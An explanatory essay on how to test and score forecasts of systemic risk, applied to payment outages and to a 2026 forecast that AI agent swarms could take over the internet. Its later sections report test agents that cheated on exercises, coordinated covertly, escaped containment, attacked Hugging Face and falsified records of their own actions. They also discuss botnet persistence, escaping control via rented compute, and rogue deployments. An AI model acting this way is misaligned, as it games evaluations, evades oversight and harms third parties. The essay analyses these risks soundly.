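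She also needs a rival claim. Her critic says that the banks' backups usually work, and he puts the chance of the collapse she describes at 1% a year. This is a better rival than "payments are perfectly safe", which one bad day would refute whatever the cause.

Both can now split their figures into steps. They agree that X has an outage of at least an hour about once a year. The claimant thinks the backups fail in 70% of these outages, cutting national payments by more than a tenth, and that one in seven of these failures lasts long enough and spreads far enough to become a collapse. That gives 0.7 × 1/7, or about 10% a year. The critic puts the two steps at 10% and one in ten, which gives 1%. They barely disagree about the second step, so most of the dispute is about whether the backups work, which can be tested in an ordinary outage.

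Finally, they publish all this with a date and name the people who will count the payments. They should also write down how the forecast would change if circumstances change. If half the banks leave X in 2028 because of the claimant's warning, she can fairly say that her original figure no longer applies, provided she stated in advance how far their departure would lower it. If the details would help an attacker, the two can keep the document private and publish only its digital fingerprint, as Sornette's team did with its bubble forecasts.

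The revised claim, which may well be wrong, now reads: "In each year from 2027 to 2031, there is a 10% chance that an outage at X will cut completed card payments and instant transfers to less than half their normal number for at least six hours in a row. Each outage of at least an hour has a 70% chance of cutting them by more than a tenth."

### Scoring the forecasts

Suppose X then has four outages, and only one cuts payments by more than a tenth. Two standard scores can be used to compare the forecasts, and lower is better for both. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened.

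| | Claimant (70%) | Critic (10%) |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score, the outage that cut payments | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| Brier score, each of the other three | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| **Average Brier score** | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| Logarithmic score, the outage that cut payments | 0.36 | 2.30 |
| Logarithmic score, each of the other three | 1.20 | 0.11 |
| **Average logarithmic score** | 0.99 | 0.65 |

The critic does better on both, although the one damaging outage counted heavily against him. His total logarithmic score is 1.35 lower, and e^1.35 is about 3.9, which is also the likelihood ratio in his favor. The logarithmic score and the likelihood ratio therefore express the same evidence.

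Under both scores, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes an event has a 30% chance can expect a Brier score of 0.21 if she says 30%, 0.30 if she says 0% to sound reassuring, and 0.70 if she says 100% to sound alarming.

The two scores differ most over rare disasters. If one person gave a collapse a 1% chance, another gave it 0.01%, and it happens, their Brier scores are 0.98 and almost 1. Their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 9.2, a much larger difference. Someone who said 0% gets an infinite logarithmic score, which later successes can't offset. People who argue about systemic risk often disagree about whether a danger is 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000, so the logarithmic score suits them better. With either score, a single event provides little evidence of a forecaster's skill.

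### What quiet years prove

Payments might also run for years without a collapse. The claimant gave each quiet year a 90% chance and the critic gave it 99%, so each quiet year favors the critic by 99/90, or 1.1 to 1. The table shows how this evidence accumulates, and how much more slowly it does so if the claimant gives collapse a lower probability.

| Quiet years | 10% a year against 1% | 5% a year against 1% | 2% a year against 1% |
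|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.04 | 1.01 |
| 10 | 2.6 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 30 | 17 | 3.4 | 1.4 |
| 100 | about 14,000 | 62 | 2.8 |

One quiet year barely tests even the 10% claim. Someone who first thought the claimant and the critic equally likely to be right should still give the claimant a 28% chance after ten quiet years, and about 5% after thirty. A single collapse would favor the claimant by 10 to 1, enough to offset about 24 quiet years. A calm decade is therefore evidence against the claim, but usually weaker evidence than critics think.

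Quiet years are even weaker evidence against a claimant who says the danger is growing. If she thinks the risk rose steadily from 1% to 10% a year over the past decade, ten quiet years favor a constant 1% by only 1.6 to 1. A rising risk may be reasonable to believe in, since banks have moved more of their software to cloud providers, but she should say so before the quiet years.

Smaller events are much more informative. If X has an outage, the critic expects payments to be almost untouched with 90% probability, and the claimant with 30%. An outage with that result therefore favors his view by 3 to 1, as much as eleven or twelve quiet years would. After three such outages the ratio is 27 to 1. If the claimant then accepted his figure for the backups and kept her own for the second step, her estimate of a collapse would fall from 10% to about 1.4% a year. She could revise it this much within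 a few years because she had derived her prediction of a collapse from a smaller prediction about the backups.

### Evidence that doesn't require a collapse

Near misses provide such evidence with the least harm. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and the operators misunderstood what was happening and shut off the emergency cooling water. The reactor was running at only 9% of full power, and they found the problem after about 20 minutes. Eighteen months later the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, and the operators made the same mistake. This time the reactor had been near full power, the valve stayed open for more than two hours, and part of the core melted. An engineer at the company that supplied both reactors had urged the company to warn other plants, but the warning never reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

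The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission runs a program that estimates, for each near miss, how likely core damage was given what had already failed. This makes it harder to read the same incident as proof of either luck or good defenses. Without such a calculation, people tend to credit the defenses. In experiments published in 2008 by Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley, people judged the manager of a space mission that had narrowly escaped failure about as favorably as the manager of a plain success.

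Stress tests calculate what an imagined shock would do, and they can produce new information. In 2009 US regulators tested 19 large banks and found that ten of them needed a combined $75 billion or so in extra capital. Stavros Peristiani, Donald Morgan and Vanessa Savino later found that investors had already worked out which banks would fall short, but not by how much. However, a pass applies only to the imagined shock. The Franco-Belgian bank Dexia passed a European stress test in July 2011 and needed a government rescue that October. The test checked whether banks had enough capital to survive a recession, but Dexia's immediate problem was that it could no longer borrow the short-term money it relied on.

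Engineers can also cause small failures on purpose, which they call fault injection. Netflix wrote a program called Chaos Monkey that switches off its own servers at random to test whether the service keeps running. On December 24, 2012, Netflix still went down for many customers because Amazon's equipment for spreading traffic among servers failed in one region. Chaos Monkey had tested the loss of single servers, a different fault. Netflix then arranged to run from several regions and rehearsed losing a whole one. When another Amazon failure hit the same region in September 2015, Netflix reported only a brief disruption and credited the rehearsals. This is the company's own account, and Netflix had changed other things in the meantime, but the two outages show how narrowly such a test applies.

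A bank could similarly cut its connection to X at 3 a.m. on a Sunday. If the backups failed at most banks that tried this, the claimant would have strong support for her 70% figure. She would learn little about whether the other banks would overload, because few people shop at that hour.

An accident can sometimes serve as an experiment. On July 8, 2022, a faulty update brought down the network of the Canadian telecom company Rogers for most of a day. Debit payments and transfers stopped across the country because Interac, which runs them, depended on Rogers. Shops whose own connections worked could generally still take credit cards. Both kinds of payment were exposed to the same outage, so the difference between them is good evidence that relying on one supplier was the weakness. Interac later said it would add a second supplier. However, Rogers is not a cloud provider, and because credit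 cards kept working, the incident might not have met the claimant's definition of a collapse.

Comparing similar systems can also separate contagion from a shared recession, which a count of bank failures can't do. In 2011, Rajkamal Iyer and José-Luis Peydró studied the sudden failure of a large cooperative bank in India after a fraud, using records of how much each other bank had lent to it. Banks that had lent it more lost more deposits, and the effect was larger for banks that were already weak.

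### Watchpoints

These methods work best when somebody already knows which link in the chain to test. In *Appraising cascading systemic risks, ‘watchpoints’, and interventions*, Oliver, Doherty and colleagues (2025) looked for such links systematically. They asked 36 experts, 12 each for air quality, biosecurity and food security, to map how problems could spread through politics, the economy, technology and the environment and harm people's health in the United Kingdom. The maps contained 39 "risk cascades", or chains of causes, with 681 watchpoints and interventions. A watchpoint is a source of data that helps show whether a chain is under way.

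The choice of data can matter a good deal. In Oliver and colleagues' pollination example, the amount of pollen that reaches crops could fall quickly, but the variety of pollinating species might decline more gradually beforehand.

They acknowledge that their pilot left too little time for the watchpoints and that the experts preferred to discuss risks already in the news. They also acknowledge that the method largely left out dangers that compound one another, which is an important gap in a study of systemic risk. They add that the watchpoints would be most useful with models of how a system might collapse.

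The study did not test whether any watchpoint gives a correct warning. Before a watchpoint's data can be used to make a prediction, someone has to specify which reading would be alarming and how often that reading occurs in ordinary years.

Oliver and colleagues believe that the complexity of systemic risks "prevents probabilistic assessment". But they asked the experts to score each cascade for likelihood and impact, and used the scores to choose four cascades per topic for closer study. People who can rank cascades by likelihood can usually give rough percentages too. Readers could then check the experts' rankings against later events, which is difficult now.

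### Acting without a test

Testing assumes that there is time to learn. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, argue that waiting for evidence is a mistake when the danger is ruin, meaning a loss from which nobody recovers, such as human extinction. They would forbid any action that might cause severe harm worldwide until the people proposing it show with near-certainty that it is safe.

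They limit this rule to harm that can spread through a whole system and cannot be undone. They think genetically modified crops qualify, because the crops can spread and breed with wild plants, but small-scale nuclear power does not, because its accidents stay local. A six-hour payment failure would be far too small and too easy to reverse for the rule to apply.

They argue in part that a record of survival proves little, and the arithmetic supports them. Thirty years without a catastrophe favor a risk of zero over a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year by only 1.003 to 1. They compare people who cite such a record to someone who thinks Russian roulette is safe because the gun didn't go off last time. Surviving one pull of a six-chambered revolver is evidence that it is empty rather than loaded with one bullet, but only by 6 to 5, which is too weak to risk a life on.

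They also argue that a small risk of ruin leads to near-certain ruin if people take it often enough. This is true if the risk stays the same each time. If people learned enough to halve it after every attempt, a risk that started at 1 in 10,000 would never add up to more than 1 in 5,000. We need evidence about new crops, not just mathematics, to tell which case they resemble.

Their most ambitious argument is that ruin is infinitely bad, so no benefit can outweigh even a tiny chance of it. But someone can usually allege ruin on the other side too. One person warns that a modified crop might destroy the world's food supply, and another that a plant disease might do so unless farmers have that crop. If any chance of ruin counts as infinitely bad, then both policies are infinitely bad, and the argument gives no reason to prefer either. Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in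 God because the possible reward is infinite, has the same problem, since some other god might punish that belief.

Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, made a broader version of this objection. He wrote that the strong form of the principle "leads in no direction at all", because regulation and inaction both create risks. Taleb and colleagues reply that he confuses local harm with global ruin. Crossing the road endangers one person, so their principle doesn't require anyone to stay at home. This reply answers many everyday examples, but not a case in which both sides allege ruin.

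For that case, their rule of thumb is to remove the source of a threat and avoid adding new interventions, which may bring systemic risks of their own. They defend it by citing nature's record of surviving trillions of variations over three billion years. The rule is more persuasive for wild plants than for banks or computer networks, which have no such record. It is also sometimes unclear what counts as removal. A government that ordered every bank to leave X within a month would be removing a dependency, but it would also be making a very risky intervention.

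When critics warn that forgoing genetically modified crops risks famine, Taleb and colleagues call this a deceitful strategy and reply that bad economic and agricultural policy causes hunger. They may be right, but their precautionary principle was supposed to make this kind of ordinary argument about evidence unnecessary.

Taleb and colleagues also argue that scientists can tell whether a risk is systemic from how a system is connected, without working out the specific harm. In Watts's model, extra links can stop a cascade as well as start one, which is a reason to doubt that claim. The Parrott Lab, a research group at the University of Georgia, objects that the chain of events Taleb and colleagues fear, in which one crop takes over the world's fields and a new disease then destroys it, ignores biological constraints. The lab's summary is more specific than much of what Taleb and colleagues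 wrote, but biologists would need a specific chain to check the danger.

Philosophers have found it hard to state a precautionary rule that is both strict and consistent. In *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, Stefánsson (2018) proved impossibility results for two plausible versions, which show how hard it is to combine precaution with any trade-off between catastrophic risks and ordinary goods. Martin Peterson had argued earlier that such rules conflict with attractive principles of rational choice. *General Cautions about Precaution* (2021) reports that others were not persuaded, including Thomas Boyer-Kassem, who thinks Peterson's assumptions are too restrictive.

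A more modest form of precaution survives these objections. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* notes that regulators often disregarded possible harms, such as lung disease from asbestos, because nobody had yet proved the connection. By the time someone did, it was often too late to prevent severe damage, so lack of proof was a bad reason for doing nothing. The legal scholar Sachs, in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, defends the principle as a way to make companies research the risks of their products before anyone gets hurt, without requiring them to eliminate all risk. This seems fair, because the company expects to profit and is usually in the best position to run the tests.

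It is reasonable to act on weaker evidence when the possible loss is larger or harder to reverse, but some evidence is still necessary. Someone who thinks that no benefit could justify extinction should choose the policy that makes extinction less likely. To identify that policy, she still needs a mechanism by which extinction could happen and some reason to think that mechanism more probable under one policy than the other.

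### When to stop arguing

Further argument about a claim is futile when neither side can name an observation that could be made before the decision is due and would change either side's estimate. The easiest way to check is to ask both sides to write down what would change their estimates, and by how much. If either side names a feasible observation, it is worth making.

In the dispute over X, the claimant and the critic might come to agree about ordinary outages but still disagree about the chance of an attack that would permanently destroy the banks' records. The claimant puts it at 1% a year and the critic at 0.01%. Neither thinks outages, drills or smaller attacks provide any evidence about an attacker this capable. Ten years without such an attack would favor the critic's estimate by only 1.1 to 1, so both could end the decade with almost the same estimates they started with.

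They may still agree on what to do. Suppose the attack would cost the country $50 billion, and that keeping copies of the records offline would prevent the entire loss. The copies are worth up to $500 million a year on her estimate and $5 million a year on his. Both should want the copies if they cost $3 million a year and neither should if they cost $1 billion a year, so the disagreement about the attacker doesn't affect the decision at either price.

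At $100 million, their estimates lead to different decisions. A government that gave the two estimates equal weight would put the risk at about 0.5% a year and buy the copies. But routinely giving estimates equal weight is dangerous, because anyone could then force a decision by naming a high enough number. The government would do better to give more weight to whoever has scored well on forecasts it could check, and to start with a measure it can later reverse, such as copying the records of the two largest banks first. It could also pay for better records of smaller attacks. Neither side now expects to learn from such records, but in ten years both might turn out to have been wrong.

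## The forecast that AI agents could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the maker of the Claude AI models, gave a warning about systemic risk. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents "could be capable of taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet". An AI agent is a model that works through a task in many steps by using software tools, and a swarm is a group of agents working together. A botnet is a network of hijacked devices that someone controls remotely. Amodei gave a time frame and a mechanism, but he did not give a probability or define what would count as failure.

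### What Amodei wrote

The forecast grew out of an incident in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Amodei argued that a more capable swarm with similar misalignment, meaning that it pursued goals its developers didn't intend, could have caused catastrophic damage. His forecast is about such a swarm. He put the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars and added that it would keep growing if AI became more powerful without the necessary guardrails. As he worded it, the takeover depends on agents becoming more capable without becoming better aligned, while the remark about guardrails concerns what happens afterwards.

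The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic chief Dario Amodei says AI industry needs to slow down* (2026) dates the essay to September 12, so the forecast window runs from March 12 to September 12, 2027. Some press reports changed the forecast. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could 'take over the entire Internet'*, shortened the window to "within half a year" in his opening paragraph. Gulf News' *Experts warn rogue-like AI bots could target critical global infrastructure* (2026), an Associated Press report, mentions only "billions of dollars in damage". Past attacks have caused billions of dollars in damage, but none has caused hundreds of billions.

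The damage estimate also suggests that Amodei didn't mean a long outage of the whole internet. The world economy produces roughly $300 billion of goods and services a day, and a month without any internet would probably cost far more than hundreds of billions of dollars. He may have meant a takeover that leaves most services running or affects only part of the internet.

### Capable of taking over what?

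"Could be capable of" describes an ability, which might exist without anyone seeing it used. An intact internet in September 2027 would therefore be only weak evidence against the forecast. As an invented example, suppose a supporter of the forecast thinks there is a 60% chance that a capable swarm will exist by then, and a critic thinks there is a 5% chance. Both think such a swarm would have a 5% chance of attempting a takeover outside a test before the deadline. The supporter then puts the chance of an attempt at 3%, and the critic puts it at 0.25%. An intact internet would favor the critic by only 1.03 to 1.

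An ordinary AI-assisted hack would not settle whether the forecast is right, since both sides expect many of those. *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) reports general agreement that AI is making cyberattacks faster, cheaper and more capable. Controlled tests of the steps that a takeover requires would provide better evidence. If the best agents of 2027 fail at a necessary step under favorable conditions, that counts against the forecast, and if they complete all the steps together, that counts strongly in its favor.

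Such tests would also need a definition of a takeover. Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify told Sabin that the more useful question is what "take over" means operationally. The internet consists of more than 70,000 separately run networks connecting billions of phones, servers, cameras and other devices. Researchers could measure a takeover by the share of devices the swarm controls, how long it keeps them, or how much damage it does. Earlier outbreaks show that these measures can give very different results.

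### Six earlier outbreaks

A worm is a program that copies itself from one machine to another. Four of the events below involved worms or similar programs that built botnets or clogged networks. NotPetya was destructive software that Russian military hackers spread through a Ukrainian accounting program. The CrowdStrike outage happened by accident when the security company sent out a faulty update. Most of the costs are rough estimates.

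| Event | Reach | Duration | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris worm, 1988 | About 6,000 computers, perhaps 10% of the internet | A few days | $100,000 to $10 million |
| Slammer, 2003 | At least 75,000 servers | Worst effects over within a day | About $1 billion |
| Conficker, 2008 | Around 10 million computers | Years | Up to $9 billion, but poorly supported |
| Mirai, 2016 | About 600,000 devices at its peak | Months, with attacks lasting hours | No reliable total |
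| NotPetya, 2017 | Organizations in more than 60 countries | Days to weeks | About $10 billion |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | 8.5 million computers | Mostly repaired within about ten days | $5.4 billion for large US companies alone |

The Morris worm reached the largest share of the internet, when the internet was small and many of its computers ran similar software. Conficker infected far more machines, but only about 1% of the personal computers then in use. Its operators did little with them beyond briefly sending spam and selling fake security software. The faulty CrowdStrike update affected less than 1% of Windows computers, yet it grounded flights and disrupted hospitals because those computers did important work. Conficker would rank first if takeover were measured by the number of devices, and NotPetya if it were measured by damage.

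Nobody took over most of the internet in the 38 years after the Morris worm, which is strong evidence only against a high annual risk. In almost all of those years, no AI agent could break into anything, so the record is better evidence about human attackers than about AI agents. Some of those human attackers were governments with plenty of money and skill, which suggests taking over the internet is either very hard or not very useful to them.

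Damage of $100 billion would be about ten times that of NotPetya, the largest of these six cases. The six are among the best-known cases of four decades, so even a $10 billion loss is rare. A forecaster who expects a $100 billion loss within a year needs to explain what has changed.

### Why spreading stops

A simple equation shows which changes would matter. Let I be the number of infected machines and V the number that the worm is able to infect. Early on, each infected machine infects others at the rate r. Later, more and more of its attempts reach machines that already have the worm, so only a fraction 1 − I/V of its attempts can succeed:

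dI/dt = rI(1 − I/V)

This is the logistic equation. The number of infections grows exponentially while I is small and stops growing when I reaches V, because no vulnerable machines are left.

Slammer infections doubled about every 8.5 seconds at first, which gives an r of 0.082 per second. The table compares Slammer with a worm that spreads twice as fast, with one machine infected at the start and V set to 75,000.

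| Time | Machines infected at Slammer's speed | Machines infected at twice the speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 133 | 14,400 |
| 2 minutes | 14,400 | 74,980 |
| 3 minutes | 72,700 | 75,000 |
| 4 minutes | 74,980 | 75,000 |

Doubling the speed gives defenders less time, but the worm still stops at 75,000 servers. The real Slammer took about ten minutes to reach 90% of the vulnerable servers, compared with less than three minutes in the equation, because its own traffic clogged the networks. Microsoft had published a patch six months earlier, so V excludes every server whose owner had installed it.

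A persistent botnet must also survive removal. If owners clean infected machines at the rate c, but the machines remain vulnerable, the equation becomes

dI/dt = rI(1 − I/V) − cI

and the number of infected machines settles at V(1 − c/r). Suppose each infected machine initially infects five others a day. If owners clean a machine after a day on average, 80% of the vulnerable machines stay infected. If they take only six hours, the share falls to 20%, and if they take less than 4.8 hours, the botnet dies out, because its reproduction number, r/c, drops below 1. Repairing the underlying flaw works better still, because it lowers V. Conficker lasted for years on computers whose owners never installed the repair.

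Many critics of the forecast object that the internet is too diverse to take over, which in this equation means that diversity keeps V small. CBS News' *Could AI really take over the internet?* (2026) and Sabin both report this objection. It is a good response to arguments based only on agents working at machine speed, because speed changes r but not V. It is weaker against the argument that agents will find many new flaws. If each flaw exposes a random 1% of devices, ten flaws expose about 10% of devices, 69 expose half, and 230 expose nine tenths. Real flaws vary greatly in how many devices they affect, and they often affect the same devices, so the true numbers could be much lower or higher. Earlier worms used only a few flaws, which their creators had to find by hand or read about.

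### Can agents find flaws and spread?

The evidence that agents can find flaws is fairly strong. According to OpenAI's technical report on the July incident, its agents exploited a previously unknown vulnerability to get out of their test environment. Sabin reports that hackers already use agents to look for such vulnerabilities. Defenders can use the same tools, and a large company can repair its software quickly, but Gulf News notes that schools, hospitals and water systems may take years. A rapid increase in known flaws could therefore enlarge V for a long time before V shrinks.

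Spreading is a separate ability, and there is less evidence for it. Sabin writes that researchers at the company Calif used AI models to help build a worm that could hijack accounts on WeChat, the Chinese messaging app, read private messages and spread to each victim's contacts without anyone clicking on anything. The worm is a serious example because WeChat has more than a billion users. However, people directed the work, and the worm targeted one app. A swarm would have to repeat this for hundreds of kinds of software to take over most of the internet.

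The Hugging Face attack provides little evidence about whether AI agents could spread across the internet. The agents entered one company, partly with login credentials that other people had left exposed. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that the agents moved through several of the company's protected systems and downloaded source code and private databases, much of it within 13 hours. That is fast, but agents would have to break into thousands of unrelated organizations in this way before the attacks resembled a takeover.

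### The Hugging Face incident

The incident is much better evidence about coordination. On July 8, 2026, OpenAI started an evaluation that gave tens of thousands of agents hacking exercises. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined what followed. Two of the three researchers work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning.

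Some of the exercises were impossible because the flaw in question couldn't be exploited, and agents with these exercises began looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but these agents noticed traces of others in a shared software store and turned it into a message board. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were using it. In total, about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

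Wijk and colleagues found that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. One agent gave hundreds of assignments to others, and many of those agents divided the work further. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work that came from that agent. Some agents ran experiments that risked failing their own exercise to give the others information. Together, the agents reached milestones that no single agent could have reached.

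Skeptics were right to question some early descriptions of this "swarm", but one of them, Newport, also had to correct his own. His article *Are We at War with AI Agent "Civilizations"?* (2026) described agent swarms as a way of managing prompts, in which one program breaks a task into steps and assigns them to others. He later added a correction because METR's findings implied that many hundreds of separately started agents had been involved. Coordination among agents that nobody had set up to work together is more worrying than one program delegating steps to others.

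The same evidence also shows poor judgment on a large scale. The agents worked out early how to generate the correct answers but didn't submit them, because they expected the scorer to read their records and reject any answer obtained by the wrong route. As far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI had never installed such a check, so hundreds of agents put days of work into fooling a nonexistent safeguard when submitting the answers could have worked. A swarm that tried to hold the internet against human defenders would need much better information about its opponents. The investigators caution that they had to leave much of the reading behind these findings to AI agents that were often unreliable.

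The test conditions affect how far the incident can be generalized to the outside world. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told Gulf News that the test environment's security was extremely lax and that the agents communicated because training had rewarded them for it. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, called the hack negligence. Reporting by Metz and Stone supports both points. They report that OpenAI had trained the model behind most of the activity to be unusually persistent and collaborative, and that one of its teams had noticed agents reaching the open internet in late May, more than a month earlier.

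OpenAI had also switched off safeguards it uses in its products, to test what the models could do. It claims that its production guardrails would have identified the incident as unsafe. If so, a customer's agents would be less likely to do the same, but an attacker can choose a model without those guardrails. Sabin reports that Anthropic's head of threat intelligence told Axios that some malicious users switched to open-source models after Claude's safeguards got in their way.

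The lax conditions explain how the agents got out, but what the agents did next still matters. Hugging Face was a real company with real defenses, and plenty of other organizations have lax security too. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI labs can no longer guarantee that agents won't swarm and escape from test environments. This makes a similar incident fairly likely, though a second break-in at one company would be far smaller in scale than a botnet covering the internet.

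### Computing power and survival

The strongest practical objection to the forecast is that AI agents need expensive computers. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Gulf News that today's best models require massive data centers to run, and that few places in the world could host them. He would find the fear more realistic if there were evidence that a model could replicate itself on other systems. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, told Sabin that an ordinary botnet costs its owner little to run, but a swarm needs a model and somewhere to run it. Lee calls this "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet", because a company can cut off a swarm that uses its commercial model, and somebody has to pay for the computing if the swarm uses an open one.

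A hijacked device doesn't have to run the model, so the objection is weaker than it looks. The agents could work in one place and send simple commands to millions of cameras and home routers, as the people behind Mirai did. Gulf News blurs the difference between the agents and these devices by calling the botnet a network of AI bots. Thickstun also overstates what a single copy needs, since large open models can run on one or a few powerful servers. Thousands of agents would need many more servers, but not a copy of the model for every device they control.

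Cost remains a limit when agents have to reason their way through each break-in. If getting into one organization took $100 of computing, getting into a million would cost $100 million. Most criminals couldn't pay that, but a government could, and a swarm that stole its computing wouldn't need to. A worm that needed no further AI reasoning once written would cost far less, but it would also stop at its own V.

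Anthony Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies. He described to Gulf News how a swarm might escape Lee's leash. An agent could arrange to run on a cloud company's machines, either by paying or by running at a customer's expense without the customer noticing. Its developer could then no longer switch it off, and it could hack more machines or find money to rent them. The cloud company could still switch the agent off if it found out.

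The UK's AI Security Institute tested the abilities this forecast requires in RepliBench, a set of 20 groups of tasks published in April 2025. The best model tested was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Given ten attempts per task, it had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in 15 of the 20 groups, but in only 9 when counting just the hardest tasks. Models could rent cloud computers and write programs that spread by themselves, but they struggled to pass identity checks and to keep copies of themselves running reliably. The institute concluded that these models posed no credible threat of replicating themselves. Much more capable models have appeared since, so that conclusion is poor evidence about what agents could do by September 2027. The successes are now better evidence than the failures, because newer models can presumably do what older ones did.

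The July incident provides only a little evidence about survival. Wijk and colleagues report that activity fell after many of the agents' runs ended on July 12, but they don't know why so many ended together. The agents had not secured a place to keep running. But OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that a message board was wiped and rebuilt, so removing one channel did not stop the agents from communicating. The agents also researched how to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7% of the records the investigators evaluated contained successful falsifications, all small. If agents got much better at this, defenders would find it harder to know which machines to clean.

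Of the five abilities, the evidence is strongest for finding flaws and coordinating, weaker for spreading and obtaining computers, and weakest for surviving removal. A takeover needs all five at once. If each had a 70% chance of being good enough by September 2027 and they were independent, the chance of all five would be about 17%. They are probably not independent, since one much better model could improve them all, so with the same 70% chances the combined chance would be higher. However, the combined chance can't be higher than the chance of the least likely ability.

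### The answer that part of the internet is enough

CBS News also reports the objection that the internet has no central switch to seize. This makes a single, instant takeover very implausible, but it also means defenders have no central way to remove a botnet. Defenders fighting the Conficker botnet had to persuade internet registries in more than 100 countries to block the addresses that infected machines would contact for instructions, and millions of machines still stayed infected.

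In the same CBS News report, the computer scientist Moshe Vardi answers that even a partial failure could be a disaster. Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel told Sabin that persistent swarms could already cause many billions of dollars in damage, since they would only need to compromise a few widely used software suppliers. NotPetya and the CrowdStrike outage support this, because both did their damage through widely installed software, though neither came close to controlling the internet.

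This is a good reason to take the danger seriously, but it is a different claim from Amodei's. Someone who predicts control of "the entire internet" and later counts a week of problems at three software companies as confirmation has lowered the threshold. Greg Notch of the security company Expel complained to Sabin that people can invent endless science-fiction plots if they don't have to show how the concept would become reality. That is a fair criticism of the full takeover forecast, because Amodei supported it only with the incident and the speed of progress. It is less fair to the partial version, whose mechanism has already caused two expensive failures without AI agents.

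### Two comparable warnings

Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators of the July incident, made a narrower forecast. In a passage quoted by the blog Lawyers, Guns & Money, she expects that within six months the most advanced agents will "likely be capable of" setting up a rogue deployment inside an AI company. In a rogue deployment, copies of a model keep running secretly, outside the company's control. She specifies a place and gives at least a rough probability, so her forecast is easier to test than Amodei's. But the company might not detect such a deployment, so its silence would be only weak evidence against her forecast. An outside evaluator could learn more by hiding a harmless program on the company's computers and checking whether the security staff found it.

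The claim of May 2026 that the internet had "only months" is harder to test than either. By itself, the phrase specifies no deadline or event, so someone could repeat it every year. Amodei's forecast at least has an end date.

### A version that could be scored

To score the forecast, Amodei or a supporter would have to separate a swarm's capabilities from its actions. They could define the event as AI agents controlling at least 100 million devices for 30 days in a row by September 12, 2027, with no person having selected the targets. That is about ten times Conficker's reach but less than 1% of all connected devices, so it would be a generous test of "the entire internet". A literal takeover would need a separate forecast, with a threshold of perhaps half of all devices. The nonprofit Shadowserver Foundation, which has long counted infected machines around the world, could count the devices.

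To test whether AI agents are able to take over the internet, an independent institute could build a network of several thousand machines with the same mix of hardware, software and overdue repairs as the real internet. A swarm of AI agents would start on one machine, with instructions to take over as many others as it could. After a week, a team of human defenders would start removing it. The network must have no connection to anything else, since the July incident began in a test environment that was supposed to be isolated.

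The table gives invented probabilities for the supporter and the critic. The first row uses the figures from their earlier disagreement.

| Result by September 12, 2027 | Supporter | Critic | If it happens | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents hold 100 million real devices for 30 days | 3% | 0.25% | 12 to 1 for the supporter | 1.03 to 1 for the critic |
| In the test, the swarm takes more than half the machines | 60% | 10% | 6 to 1 for the supporter | 2.3 to 1 for the critic |
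| It still holds a tenth after a week of removal | 40% | 4% | 10 to 1 for the supporter | 1.6 to 1 for the critic |

The last two rows overlap, so multiplying their ratios would be wrong. Success in the test would not show that a swarm would attempt a takeover unasked, which is the misalignment half of Amodei's warning. To test that, evaluators would have to count how often agents attack systems outside their task without being told to, both with the usual safeguards on and with them off.

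The two sides also need to agree in advance on how to judge the forecast if companies become more careful. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei rejects the idea that AI carries a fixed probability of disaster and reports that outside evaluators have begun working inside Anthropic. If no takeover follows, people could argue about whether such measures prevented it, as they did about the Y2K repairs. To limit that argument, a supporter might write in advance, "I put the chance of the real event at 3%, or at 1% if every leading AI company has outside evaluators with full access by March 2027."

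## Forecasts of rapid AI takeover

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a larger claim than Amodei but, unlike him, give no end date. They argue that if anyone uses present methods to build a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, it will pursue goals of its own and kill everyone as a side effect. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has warned about this for about two decades.

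### The charge of unfalsifiability

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, called the method of Yudkowsky and Soares's book closer to theology than to science. The three founded Mechanize, a company that hopes to automate all valuable work. They argue that a theory about how training shapes an AI should also predict something about today's weaker systems, and that this theory doesn't. They don't ask for a hostile superintelligence as proof. They add that Yudkowsky and Soares foresaw neither language models nor how easily companies would make them friendly, and later said their theory had been compatible with both all along.

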